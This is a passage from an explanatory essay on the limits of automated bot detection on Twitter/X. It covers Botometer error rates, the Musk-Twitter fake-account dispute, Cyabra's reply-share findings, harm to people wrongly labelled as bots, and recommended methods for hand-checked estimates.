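These objections are sound, and false positives raise another, because the 10% is a floor only if Botometer produced none. If a third of visible accounts were flagged, the 2017 error rates imply that 25% of visible accounts were bots, or 7.4% of daily users. With a false positive rate of 22%, bots would make up 5% of daily users. Without knowing the threshold, we cannot tell which rate applies.

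Musk's side also attacked Twitter's method, in which people reviewed about 100 accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter. Twitter had the stronger argument on sample size, because if 5% of a random sample of 9,000 accounts are spam, the margin of error is only about half a percentage point. The more serious risk was that reviewers might consistently mistake convincing fake accounts for real ones, and a larger sample wouldn't have helped with that.

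Twitter also pointed to press reports that Botometer had given Musk's account a score of 4 out of 5 that spring. By August the score was 1.2, according to Notebookcheck, a technology news site. One account's score is weak evidence of overall accuracy, but the change illustrates the instability that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured.

Tools other than Botometer were also involved. According to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims of fake accounts* (2022), two data scientists working for Musk had estimated the share of fake accounts at 5.3% and 11%. These figures come from Twitter's lawyer, who was opposing Musk, and the article does not explain how they were calculated. Musk later bought the company. As ABC 17 News observed when the deal was about to close, the purchase meant that the public might never see the evidence in detail or get a ruling on it.

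### A quarter of the replies

Cyabra, a company that had analysed accounts for Musk's team during the dispute, produced a similar headline figure in November 2026. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports Cyabra's finding that, at times during Georgia's race for governor, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts the company classified as inauthentic.

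This is a share of replies, which can be far higher than the share of accounts. If 5% of accounts reply a little over six times as often as everyone else, they write a quarter of all replies. "As many as" also refers to the highest periods, which included the week of a debate. An inauthentic account may also be run by hand rather than automated.

The report gives no error rates, so a reader cannot correct the figure. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts or why they attacked both candidates. The more persuasive evidence is that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other. But people watching the same debate also post at the same time, so it would help to know how often ordinary accounts do this.

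### What happens to the people who are flagged

A study that wrongly counts a paediatrician as a bot distorts its results and excludes her from the debate it describes. The vaccine study alone counted about 190,000 human accounts as bots, by Gallwitz and Kreil's estimate, and most of the account holders probably never knew.

Yang and colleagues have seen Twitter users call their opponents bots and cite Botometer as justification, which they consider a misuse of the tool. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a large study of bot accusations on Twitter since 2007, warns against treating such accusations as reliable labels for training a detector. It also calls for research into how the accusations affect the people accused, and how dismissing human opinions as "bot chatter" affects public debate.

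### Rules for sound use

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who criticize Botometer, and Yang and colleagues, who develop it, both advise researchers to label some of the accounts in their own data by hand. Yang and colleagues recommend doing this first, to check whether Botometer is useful for the research question, and then choosing the threshold that works best on the labelled accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser want the sample to include accounts on both sides of the threshold and to cover each language or topic separately. If a study makes claims about the number of bots, they recommend checking every flagged account by hand where possible.

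A sample from both sides also gives an estimate that needs no borrowed error rates. Suppose a detector flags 20% of accounts. A researcher checks 200 flagged accounts and finds 60 bots, then checks 200 of the rest and finds four. The estimated share of bots is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%,

with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The four missed bots contribute a fifth of the total, which a check of flagged accounts alone would have left out. The estimate is still only as good as the hand labels.

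Cresci and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis at several thresholds and publishing the labelling criteria together with the accounts and their scores. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also ask for account lists, and Gallwitz and Kreil would ignore any study without one. A public list of "bots" may include thousands of real people, a problem none of them discusses at length. Titling the list "accounts scoring above 0.5" would allow the same checks without accusing anyone of being a bot.

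Yang and colleagues prefer to compare groups by their whole score distributions rather than by the number of accounts above a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against comparing distributions because they can differ between groups with the same share of bots, and even between groups of humans. The comparison makes sense if the humans in the two groups would get similar scores, which researchers can test with a labelled sample. German and American politicians, for example, would not get similar scores.

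This advice applies to research on groups. Yang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from one account's score, and a platform or employer that wants to act against a person needs stronger evidence than a researcher who wants an average. In a population like Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's German one, suspending every account that scored above 0.76 would affect about 625 accounts in 10,000, about 475 of which would belong to people. A person should therefore review each case using evidence beyond the score, such as which software sent the posts.

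The account's owner should also be able to contest the finding before anyone acts on it. The researchers do not recommend this, but it follows from their error rates, and it can take little effort. Gallwitz and Kreil settled three cases by sending a message. A written reply is weaker proof now that bots can use language models, so a platform may need to ask for more. In 2022, Twitter was already locking millions of accounts a week that failed checks such as confirming a phone number. Passing such a check shows that a person is available, but that person may still use software to post.
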